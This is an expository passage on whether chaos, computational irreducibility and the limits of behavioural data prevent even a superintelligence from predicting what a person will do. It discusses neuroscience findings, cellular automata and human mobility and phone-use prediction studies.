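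Other work suggests that the timing of neurons' spikes can be reliable when the senses are driving the cortex. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, simulated a piece of rat cortex, including the random release of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Its activity diverged rapidly and chaotically, but even weak input from the thalamus could temporarily overcome the chaos and make neurons fire at reliable times. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as theoretically possible.

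Researchers disagree about whether the whole human brain is normally chaotic. Random noise can look much like chaos in an EEG recording, so researchers compare the recording with surrogates, which are random signals with the same linear properties, such as the mix of frequencies. If a supposed measure of chaos gives similar results for both, it isn't evidence of chaos. Korn and Faure report that most attempts to demonstrate chaos in the resting brain failed because the recordings were barely distinguishable from filtered noise. The recordings do contain some nonlinear structure, but this isn't enough to establish chaos. In 2003, Korn and Faure considered the proof of chaos convincing only for nerve fibres, single cells and coupled cells. The brain may instead usually operate close to the boundary between chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour, where λ would be near zero and small errors would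 take a long time to grow.

The main estimate of how quickly errors grow in a whole brain comes from epileptic seizures, but the evidence that seizures are chaotic is mixed. AI Impacts calls them clearly chaotic and gives a doubling time of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a millionfold better measurement would extend a prediction by 6 to 10 seconds. However, Theiler (1995), in *On the evidence for low-dimensional chaos in an epileptic electroencephalogram*, re-examined a published case and, according to Korn and Faure, found that surrogate data closely matched its supposed signs of chaos. Later papers also disagree. *Automatic detection and prediction of epileptic EEG signals based on nonlinear dynamics* reports that Lyapunov exponents fall during seizures as the brain becomes more orderly, while *Microscale Neuronal Activity Collectively Drives Chaotic and Inflexible Dynamics at the Macroscale* describes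 seizures as chaotic. Even if seizures are chaotic, they are a poor guide to how quickly errors grow when someone makes an ordinary decision, such as whether to catch a bus.

### The argument that chaos limits a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson base their doubts about predicting people on chaos. Every measurement has some error, and chaotic processes amplify it. Better instruments can remove some of the error, but not the part that comes from quantum effects. There is therefore a limit to how well a chaotic system can be predicted, and extra intelligence can't raise it.

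AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Chess leaves plenty of room for improvement, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. But neither a human nor a superintelligence can plan a shot in pinball if the ball will bounce between the disks more than a few times before it returns. On this view, predicting a person is partly like playing pinball, because where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching its behaviour within about a second.

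The one-second figure needs some care, because how far ahead a copy can predict depends on its initial error as well as the doubling time. With a doubling time of 0.5 seconds, a copy with an initial error of one part in a million would take about 10 seconds to go badly wrong. With the inferior olive's doubling time of 5 to 10 milliseconds, predicting one second ahead would require 100 to 200 bits of precision. Going from the width of an atom to the Planck length, where physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to break down, takes only about 82 bits. The one-second claim is therefore convincing for processes as fast as the inferior olive's, but not for everything the brain does.

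The argument also depends on errors growing at every scale from molecules to behaviour, instead of averaging out along the way. AI Impacts acknowledges that this is hard to show, but thinks it is likely for at least some parts of the brain in some circumstances.

Even where chaos defeats exact prediction, it can leave the statistics predictable. A standard example is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). On average, a small error doubles at every step, so a predictor that knows the starting value to one part in a million loses track of x after about 20 steps. Yet for almost any starting value, x is above 0.75 in one third of all steps in the long run, so a predictor can state that probability without knowing where x started.

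A person's behaviour may not have such stable statistics. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the statistics change unpredictably, while others can settle into different patterns depending on how they start. A woman who catches the same bus every morning might change jobs after a chance conversation, and her old habits would then be a poor guide. Until something like that happens, they can support good forecasts. AI Impacts suggests that rules of thumb about people might beat a detailed brain simulation at longer horizons, just as historical averages beat weather simulations after 10 days.

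### From spikes to actions

Most arguments about chaos in the brain concern which neurons fire and when, but a specific prediction is about what the person does, and many patterns of firing can produce the same action. The woman's neighbour can predict on Sunday evening that she will leave for work between 8:00 and 8:15 on Monday. If errors in whatever determined her departure doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and nothing corrected them, a prediction made at midnight would need 58,000 to 96,000 bits of precision. The neighbour is often right without measuring a single neuron, so her departure can't depend that sensitively on the state of her brain.

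Large groups of neurons can be steadier than their members. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second on average, with the spikes arriving independently at random. The standard deviation of its count in one second is about 3 spikes, or 32 per cent of the average. For 10,000 such neurons together, it is about 316 spikes out of 100,000, or 0.3 per cent. According to *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns*, researchers commonly assume this kind of averaging but still debate how much information the timing of spikes carries. The averaging fails if the neurons' errors are correlated, since 10,000 neurons that all err in the same direction are no steadier than one.

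The brain can also produce a stable result without averaging independent neurons. In the model network of *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, individual spikes varied greatly, but the representation of a stimulus stayed stable. The network had many more neurons than it needed, so many different firing patterns could represent the same stimulus.

Some circuits actively correct errors. Korn and Faure describe an experiment on the neurons that produce a rhythm in a lobster's digestive system. After researchers disabled the pacemaker cell and blocked the connections between the other neurons, those neurons fired irregularly. When the researchers replaced the pacemaker with an electronic neuron, regular bursts returned immediately. In another experiment, inhibitory signals were enough to steady a neuron that fired irregularly by itself.

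People also correct errors in their plans. A woman who loses two minutes looking for her keys may skip her coffee to make up the time. Suppose each part of her morning routine adds at most two minutes of new delay, and during each part she makes up half of any earlier delay. Even if every part adds the full two minutes, her total delay approaches four minutes and never exceeds it. Old errors shrink as new ones arrive, whereas in a chaotic system they would grow. The exact minute of her departure would still be uncertain.

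Small differences are most likely to change an action when the options are closely balanced. Suppose random activity in the brain shifts the balance between two options by an amount with a standard deviation of one unit. If a woman's reasons for going to work outweigh her reasons for staying at home by four units, this noise would reverse her decision on only about one morning in 30,000. If she likes two cafés equally, the noise determines which one she visits. Even with complete information about her preferences, a predictor would then be right only half the time, unless it could also predict the noise.

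The activity of a single neuron can sometimes affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites experiments in which rodents detected the electrical stimulation of one cell in the cortex. The stimulation made that cell fire a rapid burst, a much larger disturbance than one extra spike. Nobody has measured how often a single spike changes a human decision. Measuring this would require returning a person to exactly the same state and letting them decide again with one spike added.

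Once a closely balanced choice has gone one way, its consequences can keep growing outside the brain. At one café the woman may meet a friend and hear about a concert, while at the other she may spend the time reading. Her conversations that day will differ, and they may lead to different plans for the following week. She would probably still go to work the next morning either way, because her job and habits bring her back to the same routine. Nothing similar brings her back to the same exact words, so the sentence she says on 14 March can depend on many small earlier differences.

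Chaos can also make her actions unpredictable even if her brain isn't chaotic. Nobody can tell on 1 December whether it will rain on the afternoon of 14 March, because weather simulations are useful for only about 10 days ahead. If she walks home when it is dry and takes the bus when it rains, a predictor could know her rule perfectly and still have to rely on how often it rains in March.

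## Whether a prediction can skip the steps

Suppose a predictor knew the exact state of the woman, her city and everything else that could affect her before 14 March, as well as the laws by which all of it changes. Chaos would not be a problem, because there would be no initial error to grow. But the predictor might still have to work through every moment between now and then to find out what she will say.

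Some predictions can skip the steps. Astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet from Kepler's laws without following the molecules inside it. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argued that many other processes have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to go through the steps or do an equivalent amount of work. He called this computational irreducibility, and he still applies it to new subjects, including the shapes of living things in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (Wolfram, 2026).

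In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram suggested that human brains are irreducible too, and that this is "the ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will". On this view, even if our brains follow definite laws, nobody could use those laws to learn our decisions without going through something like the process of deciding. Krumm and Müller's *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021) quotes this passage and Selmer Bringsjord's objection that a will can appear free without being free. That objection doesn't affect the claim about prediction, which depends only on whether a shortcut exists.

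### Rules with and without a known shortcut

Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each has a row of cells, which are black (1) or white (0), and a rule for producing the next row. The colour of each new cell depends on the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and the rule assigns a colour to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255. The starting row is known exactly and nothing happens by chance, so any difficulty in predicting a later row comes from the computation alone.

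When a pattern starts from one black cell, row n can be up to 2n + 1 cells wide, so working out the first thousand rows takes about a million updates. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, show that rule 158 has a shortcut, because its even-numbered rows repeat the pattern 1110 and end with a 1. Anyone can therefore produce row 1,000 by writing 1110 five hundred times and adding a 1, for a total of 2,001 cells, without computing the earlier rows.

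Nobody has found a shortcut like this for rule 30, though one might exist. The left side of its pattern settles into stripes, but the right side stays irregular, and the middle column looks like a series of coin tosses. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, nobody has yet proved whether that column ever repeats, although Wolfram has offered a prize for the answer.

### Defining irreducibility

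Zwirn and Delahaye call a process irreducible if every program that predicts it must follow approximately the same path as the process. They reject the simplest definition, which requires exactly the same states, because a program could get round it by making a trivial change to every state and undoing the change at the end.

Let f(n) be the state of the process after n steps, and T(n) the time that the fastest step-by-step program needs to reach it. Another program, M, follows approximately the same path if it produces data r(1), r(2), ..., r(n − 1) in order on its way to f(n), and a single conversion program can turn each r(i) into f(i) in F(i) steps, where

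F(n) / (T(n)/n) → 0 as n grows

Since T(n)/n is the average time per step, this means recovering the true state from M's data must take far less time than computing a step. The process is computationally irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n follows approximately the same path.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can be much faster than such a process. Suppose we modify M so that it converts its data and writes out each true state as it goes. All the conversions together add a negligible amount of time compared with T(n). The modified program is now a step-by-step program, so it can't beat the fastest one, and the original M can't have been much faster either. If M takes time T_M(n), there is a constant c such that, for all large n,

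T(n) ≤ c × T_M(n)

A computer that can't skip any steps of an irreducible process can still get ahead by carrying out each step more quickly. If it ran the process a thousand times faster than a brain does, it would have the answer long before the person acted. The amount of computation required depends on which steps affect what the person does. A brain model with simplified neurons is within reach of large data centres, but if the movements of individual molecules matter, the predictor would probably need far more hardware components than the person has molecules.

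The definition also concerns programs that work for every n. For any single n, there is always a fast program that prints the right answer, although someone has to know the answer to write it. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, gives an example of a process that is irreducible but often easy to predict. It uses a function f whose values can't be computed without going through all the steps, and forms a new list by putting a 1 after each value of f. Every second entry in the list is trivial to predict, but the list still counts as irreducible because infinitely many entries have no shortcut. In the same way, a person's life could be irreducible as a whole and still contain many events that are easy to foresee.

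Zwirn and Delahaye prove that a universal machine, which can run any program given to it, cannot be sped up by more than a factor of about (log n)². This rules out a large speed-up that works for every program, but a particular program may still have a shortcut. They do not prove that any particular system is irreducible by their definition, but they name candidates, including rule 30, rule 110, the list of prime numbers and the chaotic rule 4x(1 − x) with a limited number of digits.

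Another of their candidates, the powers of 2, looks doubtful. Zwirn later noted that a program can compute powers of 3 while skipping many of the earlier ones. It can reach 3^16 by squaring four times, passing through only 3^2, 3^4 and 3^8. Zwirn also cites work by Reisinger and colleagues on a game that had a shortcut under its original rules but seemed to have none when they described it in a different, equivalent way. A process can therefore look irreducible because nobody has found the right description. The claim that human brains are irreducible is also a conjecture, and nobody has come close to proving it.

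### Predicting less than everything

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an irreducible process might become predictable if predicted in less detail. They tried coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables but still follows its own rules. They divided the cells of an automaton into blocks of N and gave each block a single coarse value. For example, a block might count as black only if all its cells were black. They then checked whether the coarse values followed a rule of their own.

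In N steps, a cell can influence only cells up to N places away, so the new state of a block depends on that block and its two neighbours. Let x1, x2 and x3 be the patterns in three neighbouring blocks, and y1, y2 and y3 another set of patterns. Let f_N give the middle block after N steps, and let C turn a block into its coarse value. The coarse rule works only if

C(f_N[x1, x2, x3]) = C(f_N[y1, y2, y3])

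whenever C(x1) = C(y1), C(x2) = C(y2) and C(x3) = C(y3). In other words, if two rows look the same after coarse-graining, they must still look the same N steps later, whatever detail was discarded. The predictor can then coarse-grain the starting row and run the simpler rule. The answer will be the same as if it had run the full automaton and coarse-grained the result.

Israeli and Goldenfeld had to find suitable groupings by trial and error. Blocks of four cells have 16 possible patterns, so there are 65,534 (2^16 − 2) ways to sort these patterns into two coarse colours without putting them all in one. For blocks of five, there are more than four billion. They tried every two-colour grouping for blocks of up to four cells and used another method to look for groupings with more colours.

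In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. They suspect that larger blocks would work for these too, and that they lacked the computing power to find them. In their tests on other automata, the chance of finding a coarse rule approached certainty as the rules became more structured, and the rules that govern large blocks are highly structured.

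The figure of 240 makes prediction sound easier than it is, because some of the coarse rules give almost no information. Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, so Israeli and Goldenfeld treat it as irreducible, using a looser definition than Zwirn and Delahaye's. It never produces the pattern 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If 01010 counts as black and every other block of five counts as white, all the blocks will be white from the first coarse step onwards. This prediction is always right, but it would hardly ever be useful. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a coarse version of rule 110 that keeps 63 of the 64 possible patterns in a block of six, which discards too little to help much.

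Other coarse rules are more informative. A 14-colour automaton designed by Albert and Culik can also carry out any computation. One version has a four-colour coarse description that keeps three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out more complicated details. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the space ahead is empty. Grouping its cells in pairs and counting the cars in each pair gives a three-colour rule that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

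An irreducible system can also have a part that is easy to predict. Suppose each cell contains a letter, which follows rule 110, and a digit, which follows the very simple rule 128. Predicting the whole system is as hard as predicting rule 110, but anyone who wants only the digits can ignore the letters.

### Working one rule by hand

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A new cell is black if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001 (1 is black, 0 is white), and white otherwise. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the rule has a simpler coarse version, which groups cells into blocks of three and counts a block as black only if all three of its cells are black. Three steps of rule 146 then correspond to one step of rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it are black.

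The table shows rule 146 applied to two rows of 15 cells. The rows differ only in the fourth block, which is 101 in row A and 010 in row B. Dots mark cells that depend on neighbours outside the row.

| Step | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 111 111 101 100 | 111 111 111 010 100 |
| 1 | ·11 111 111 000 01· | ·11 111 110 000 01· |
| 2 | ··1 111 110 100 1·· | ··1 111 101 000 1·· |
| 3 | ··· 111 100 011 ··· | ··· 111 000 101 ··· |

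The shortcut starts from the coarse description, which is 11100 for both rows because each has three black blocks followed by two white ones. One step of rule 128 turns the middle three values into 100, because only the second block has black blocks on both sides. The full calculation gives the same result for both rows, since after three steps the second block is 111 and the third and fourth are not. The exact cells in those last two blocks differ between A and B, but their coarse values are the same.

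The shortcut works because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in the row above. Those five can come only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block can therefore be black after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were black at the start. For the same reason, a long run of black cells loses one cell at each end on every step, so we can predict its length by subtraction. A run of 101 black cells will be 21 cells long after 40 steps, whatever the surrounding cells do.

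The discarded detail still affects how the automaton develops. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed one small segment of a starting row, and under rule 146 the differences kept spreading. The coarse description stayed the same, however, because the original and altered segments had the same coarse value. So a small difference can keep growing without making every question about the future harder to answer.

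### Three questions about one person

The same test applies to people. A question has a shortcut if its answer depends only on a few variables that the predictor can follow. The other details must stay irrelevant, because some that don't matter now might affect the answer later.

Whether a woman attends her own wedding tomorrow depends mainly on whether she and her partner still want to marry, are well enough, and can get there. She could sleep badly, change her shoes or have a different conversation at breakfast and still go. If her taxi didn't arrive, she would find another way to get there. A prediction can therefore skip the details of her morning, although it isn't very informative, since nearly everyone attends their own wedding. If she has serious doubts, this shortcut may fail, because something her sister says that morning could decide whether she goes.

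A person's tastes, the menu, the price and what she ate yesterday might narrow down what she will order for lunch without settling it. Suppose these give a 60 per cent chance of soup, 30 per cent of salad and 10 per cent of a sandwich. A calibrated predictor would have an average logarithmic score of 1.3 bits, compared with 4.3 bits for giving 20 dishes equal probability, so these few variables would remove about 3 bits of uncertainty. The rest may depend on details such as the smell from the kitchen or what the person ahead of her orders. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted only coarse rules that were always right, but a rule that gives probabilities is still useful for predicting people.

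A language model can use the previous words to narrow down her next word without simulating her brain. If she has just said "thank", the next word will probably be "you". Most words are harder to predict, because she could continue in several ways and a small change in what she is thinking could alter her choice. At about 55 bits for a ten-word sentence, the uncertainty averages 5.5 bits per word, equivalent to an even choice among about 45 words, which is still far fewer than her whole vocabulary. But this shortcut needs the conversation so far, so it doesn't help with the March sentence.

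A powerful optimiser might find shortcuts that people have missed, since finding them is a search problem. It might find, for instance, that the woman's lunch depends on how late her last meeting ran. But greater intelligence can't reduce the number of things an answer depends on.

### Whether a prediction must contain the person

Krumm and Müller propose computational sourcehood, a stronger idea than irreducibility. They imagine a cook named John who can make thousands of breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, researchers scan John and his apartment perfectly and start a simulation on a computer locked in a safe. The simulation correctly predicts the omelette, but the researchers don't know whether it will finish before breakfast.

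Krumm and Müller argue that whether John chose freely depends on whether the simulation also had to represent his memory of his wife, not on the timing. A process is the computational source of its behaviour if, typically, the only way to reproduce that behaviour is to simulate the process step by step, including everything in it that affects the result. If John is the source of his choices in this sense, any computer that fully predicts them, however long it takes, must contain another version of the thoughts that produced them.

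They conjecture that this is true of most programs, but have not managed to state the conjecture in a form they can prove. It can't be true of all programs. For example, a program might compute an enormous prime number, throw it away and print nothing. A computer that recognised this program could skip the calculation and get the same result.

It is also hard to say when one program contains another. A computer could simulate John but encrypt almost all of the simulation, so that no simple method of reading its memory could find his thoughts. But with a more powerful method, even a computer that only counts could seem to contain John, because the method could take the number, simulate John for that many steps and report the result. Krumm and Müller's latest version requires similar states of John to correspond to similar states of the computer, but they have not defined "similar" precisely.

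A proof of the conjecture wouldn't rule out partial predictions, because the conjecture concerns computers that reproduce all of a program's output for every possible input. A predictor doesn't need to know what John will cook to predict whether he will eat breakfast at home, and it may not need to represent his memories at all. To predict whether he will make the omelette, it probably has to represent something about his wife, but a note that he makes it on her birthday might be enough. As in Aaronson's argument, the case for a second John is strongest if the predictor has to foresee every choice.

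An observer can also partly predict what an agent will do without access to its internal workings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that an observer can use AI agents' past behaviour to narrow down what they will do in new situations, assuming only that the agents are competent. The resulting limits are tight, meaning that nobody could narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions.

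### How much a predictor needs to know

The online essay *Dreams of AIXI* claims that simulation is the core of intelligence. AIXI is a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent machine with unlimited computing power. In a forum discussion of the idea, one participant argued that almost nobody needs to predict an agent's complete behaviour. Someone interested in how a chess program will do may only need to know that it will follow the rules and win. A model of what causes the program's behaviour could predict that without predicting every move.

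Another participant replied that people often want exact predictions for a particular case. Aircraft designers want to know how their aircraft will fly at 20,000 feet, and a perfect simulation of a chess program could help someone write a program that always beats it. The aircraft example partly supports the first view, though, because engineers simulate the flow of air without following its molecules. A stronger chess player can usually win without knowing the opponent's next move.

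The detail a predictor needs therefore depends on what it is trying to do. A burglar needs to know that the woman will be out all afternoon, but not what she will be saying at 3:20. A shop deciding how much soup to make needs to know roughly how many customers will order it, but not which ones. In rock-paper-scissors, however, a player needs to predict the opponent's exact choice, and knowing that the opponent will follow the rules doesn't help.

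## Predicting from habits and recent actions

A record of what someone has done before is the most common basis for a shortcut prediction. Suppose a phone has logged where a woman went first on 100 working mornings. She went straight to work on 70 of them, to a café on 25 and to a gym on 5. A predictor that always guessed "work" would have been right 70 times. Now suppose that 20 of those mornings were Fridays, when she went to the café 15 times, to work four times and to the gym once. A predictor that guessed "café" on Fridays and "work" on other days would have been right 81 times.

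The optimiser could keep dividing the record, for instance into wet and dry Fridays, but each division leaves fewer mornings to count. If the log contains only two wet Fridays after a late night, and she went to the gym on both, that could easily be a coincidence. Predicting well from habits depends largely on deciding which past occasions resemble the present one.

A predictor can also use what she has just done. The simplest method is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next place depend only on the current one. If she has usually gone from the gym to the supermarket, the chain predicts the supermarket whenever she is at the gym. More complex versions use the last two or more places.

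### The highest accuracy a record allows

The entropy of an outcome is its average uncertainty in bits, which is also the average logarithmic score of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The entropy rate of a record is the average uncertainty about the next entry for someone who knows all the earlier ones. If a man spends every day at work and every night at home, and we log his location once each day and once each night, the two places are equally common in the record. The entropy is therefore 1 bit if we ignore the order of the entries, but the entropy rate is zero because the earlier entries make the next one certain.

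Fano's inequality turns an entropy rate into a maximum accuracy. Suppose there are N options and the best guess is right with probability P. For a given P, the uncertainty is greatest when the other N − 1 options are equally likely. The entropy is then

H(P) + (1 − P) log2(N − 1), where H(P) = −P log2 P − (1 − P) log2(1 − P)

H(P) is the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The other term is the uncertainty about which of the remaining options will happen if it is wrong. Real probabilities can't be more uncertain than this, so the entropy rate S is at most equal to this expression. The expression falls as P rises, so the highest accuracy compatible with S is the solution of

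S = H(P) + (1 − P) log2(N − 1)

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same limit applies to average accuracy over a long record in which some moments are easier to predict than others.

For example, suppose there are 50 places and the entropy rate is 0.8 bits. If P is 0.925, H(P) is 0.384 and the other term is 0.075 × log2(49), or 0.421. The total is 0.805 bits, very close to the entropy rate, so no predictor could be correct more than about 92.5 per cent of the time.

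Even the best possible predictor might not reach this limit. The calculation assumes that whenever the best guess fails, the woman is equally likely to be at any of the other 49 places. If she were instead always choosing between two places, with the same 0.8 bits of uncertainty, she would go to the likelier one only about 76% of the time, and no predictor could be right more often than that.

### The 93 per cent figure

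In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) applied this method to three months of phone records. From about 10 million people, they chose 50,000 who had used at least three phone masts and averaged at least one call every two hours. Whenever someone used their phone, the company recorded the nearest mast, which typically covered about 3 square kilometres. For a typical person, the researchers had no location for about 70 per cent of the hours in the three months. They dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps and estimated what each remaining person's entropy rate would have been with complete records.

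If a typical person had moved at random among the places they visited, their location each hour would have carried about 6 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. The actual uncertainty, measured as the entropy rate, was about 0.8 bits. The upper limit on how accurately a person's location could be predicted was close to 93 per cent for most people, and nobody's was below 80 per cent. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about 10 kilometres of home, and age and sex made no significant difference.

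Song and colleagues' 93 per cent figure is an upper limit on how accurately someone's location can be predicted, and they did not build a predictor to see how close one could get. Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010) applied this limit to behaviour in general. Knowing that a woman is somewhere within a particular area of 3 square kilometres doesn't reveal whether she is working, arguing or asleep. Even a predictor that reached the limit would get her location wrong for about 12 of the 168 hours in a week.

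Song and colleagues identified the area where each person was most often found during each hour of the week. People were in that usual area about 70 per cent of the time. The figure was about 90 per cent at night, but fell around noon and between 6 and 7 in the evening, when many people were travelling. Guessing the usual area is more useful for long-range prediction than the method behind the 93 per cent figure, which assumes that the predictor knows where the person was up to an hour ago. A predictor could make this guess months ahead, provided the person's routine stayed the same.

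The ceiling on accuracy is an estimate, because measuring an entropy rate exactly would require an endless record. Song and colleagues used a method from data compression. For each position in the record, it finds the length of the shortest sequence starting there that has not appeared earlier. In a repetitive record these sequences are long, because most short ones have appeared before. If the record has n entries and the average length is Λ, the estimated entropy rate is log2(n)/Λ bits. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) reports that this estimate approaches the true value slowly and is usually too high, especially for short records. An entropy estimate that is too high makes the estimated ceiling too low, so a good predictor could exceed it.

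Counting too many places as possible next stops raises the calculated limit on predictability. The original calculation counted every place in a person's record, even one on the other side of the country. Smith and colleagues instead counted how many different places the person had gone to directly from each place, and used the largest count. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* reports that this reduced the limit to between 81 and 85 per cent.

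### Predicting where someone goes next

Location forecasts often succeed because people stay where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) measured how much this contributes to the high limits on predictability in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*. They used phone location data from 604 people in a Danish study, most of them students. With hourly steps and squares 1.7 kilometres wide, similar to the scale of the 2010 study, the limit was 95.5 per cent. Predicting that people would stay in the same square was right 88.3 per cent of the time.

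They then removed the repeated entries, so that each record listed only moves from one place to another, and defined places much more finely, as clusters of points a few metres apart. The limit fell to 71.1 per cent. A Markov chain correctly predicted the next place only 39.8 per cent of the time. People who chose among more places were harder to predict, and extroverts were slightly harder to predict than introverts, but how far people travelled made no difference.

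Smaller areas make location harder to predict, because the predictor must tell apart places that a larger area would combine. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which the limit on accuracy was about 93 per cent for areas of 3 square kilometres and 90 per cent for areas of 0.15 square kilometres. Shorter time steps make location easier to predict if correctly predicting that someone stays put counts as a success, because people have less time to move to a different area.

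*Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* studied 454 people from the same Danish project and found a similar limit of 68 per cent on how often a person's next place could be predicted. The best model, which used the current place and the hour of the week, was right less than 45 per cent of the time. Adding data on calls, texts and nearby Bluetooth devices barely helped.

One reason was that 20 to 25 per cent of stops were at places the person had not visited earlier in the study. A predictor that chooses only from known places gets all of these wrong. Even after months of recording, people went to about four new places a week, and they visited about 70 per cent of all their places only once. The researchers also tried to predict when someone would go somewhere new. Their best model identified 65 per cent of these visits, but only 30 per cent of its predictions of a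 new place were correct. Students move between classes and may have less regular days than people with one workplace, so the woman who leaves for work at 8:00 could be easier to predict than they were.

How people create a record also matters. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) used data from apps where people choose to announce their location. The limit for a typical user was about 40 per cent on Gowalla and 50 per cent on Weeplaces. People may not bother to announce each arrival at the office, so such records probably leave out some of their most predictable moves.

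At the other extreme, Lu, Wetter and colleagues, in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, studied 500,000 phone users in Ivory Coast and found a limit of 88 per cent. Markov chains were right 87 per cent of the time for stationary records and 95 per cent for non-stationary ones. The 88 per cent is an overall figure, so accuracy on some records can exceed it. The task was easy because the model only had to name the prefecture, an area like a county, where each person would be at the end of the day. A more intelligent predictor would have little room to improve on these results. In the Danish data, the Markov chain's accuracy in predicting the next place is about 30 percentage points below the limit. A better predictor might close some of that gap, but nobody knows how much, because the limit may be out of reach.

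### Eight actions on a phone

Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, tried to predict what people would do on their phones. They used 1.9 million screenshots from 20 people over four weeks, covering about 1,800 hours of phone use. An AI model described what the person was doing in the screenshots, producing a record of about 360,000 actions that averaged about 15 seconds each.

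Their system, LongNAP, receives a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight, or roughly two minutes of phone use. It first writes a short note about what the person seems to be doing, then uses the note to search a memory of its earlier notes about that person. In one example, someone has just read critical reviews of a research paper. The search finds notes that this person tends to put off writing, shares out work among colleagues and prefers to contact them on Slack. LongNAP then writes a new note with this information and predicts that the person will look at their experiments and message their co-authors. During training, it makes several attempts at each prediction. Attempts closer to what the person did earn a higher reward, and the best note goes into the memory.

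There are many ways to describe the same action, so Shaikh and colleagues used another language model as a judge. It gave each predicted sequence a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the real one. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the main actions match but some details differ or come in a different order. In one example that scored 0.6, the person opened a browser and studied charts of an experiment in both sequences, but the specific charts and the next actions differed. A prediction that someone would watch music videos scored 0 when the person instead analysed experiments.

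The researchers trained a separate model for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. On average, 17.1 per cent of the predicted sequences scored at least 0.5. The researchers measured LongNAP's confidence by having it make 20 predictions from the same starting point and checking how similar these were. In the 10 per cent of cases where the predictions were most similar, 25.9 per cent of predictions scored at least 0.5. The figure was 36.3 per cent if any of the 20 predictions could count, but a real predictor has to choose one before the person acts.

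LongNAP's average score was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best general-purpose model the researchers tried. Training on the individual helped a lot. For five of the people, the researchers also tested a model that was trained only on others but had a memory of notes about the person it was predicting. It scored between 0.21 and 0.31, while the models trained on those five people themselves scored between 0.34 and 0.41. Some people were much easier to predict than others. Across all 20, average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, and one of the two people with the highest score used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys.

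The judge's scores also determined LongNAP's rewards during training, so the system may partly have learned what the judge tends to score highly. However, when two of the researchers compared predictions without using the scores, they preferred LongNAP's to those of other methods 79 per cent of the time.

A score of 1 is not a realistic target either. In a separate test on computer use, the researchers compared AI descriptions based only on screenshots with human descriptions of the same sessions, and the average score was 0.60. A score of 0.38 for predicting what will be on the screen is therefore better than it sounds.

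### Four months of one person's life

Predicting that someone will repeat what they have just done is a strong baseline over short ranges. *NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with this baseline, using a much broader record of one person. A volunteer wore camera glasses for 795.5 hours over 126 days, though they recorded nothing on 18 of those days. The glasses took a picture every second and recorded sound and where the volunteer was looking. They captured about 39 per cent of the volunteer's waking life, including study, meals, travel and guitar practice.

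AI models described the recordings in short sentences and then grouped these into progressively broader activities, giving five levels of detail. For the main test, the researchers chose 1,000 moments from the volunteer's record and 500 from EgoLife, an earlier set of recordings of six people over a week. Language models read the 50 events before each moment and predicted what came next. The best scored 0.38 for the next event and 0.20 for the next ten. Repeating the most recent event as the prediction scored 0.21, and repeating the last ten scored 0.14.

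A score of 0.38 does not mean that 38 per cent of the predictions were right. It measures how similar the predicted and actual descriptions are in meaning. Let s be the similarity of a prediction, and b the average similarity of events picked at random from the same level of detail. The score is

(s − b)/(1 − b)

or zero if this is negative. A random guess therefore scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. At the second level of detail, b is about 0.4, so a similarity of 0.7 gives a score of 0.5. For ten events, the method first lines up the two sequences, with a penalty for missing or extra events. Predicting that the volunteer would work out at a fitness centre with colleagues scored 0.69 when the real event was simply a gym session. Predicting that the volunteer would read a document scored 0 when they were getting ready to sleep.

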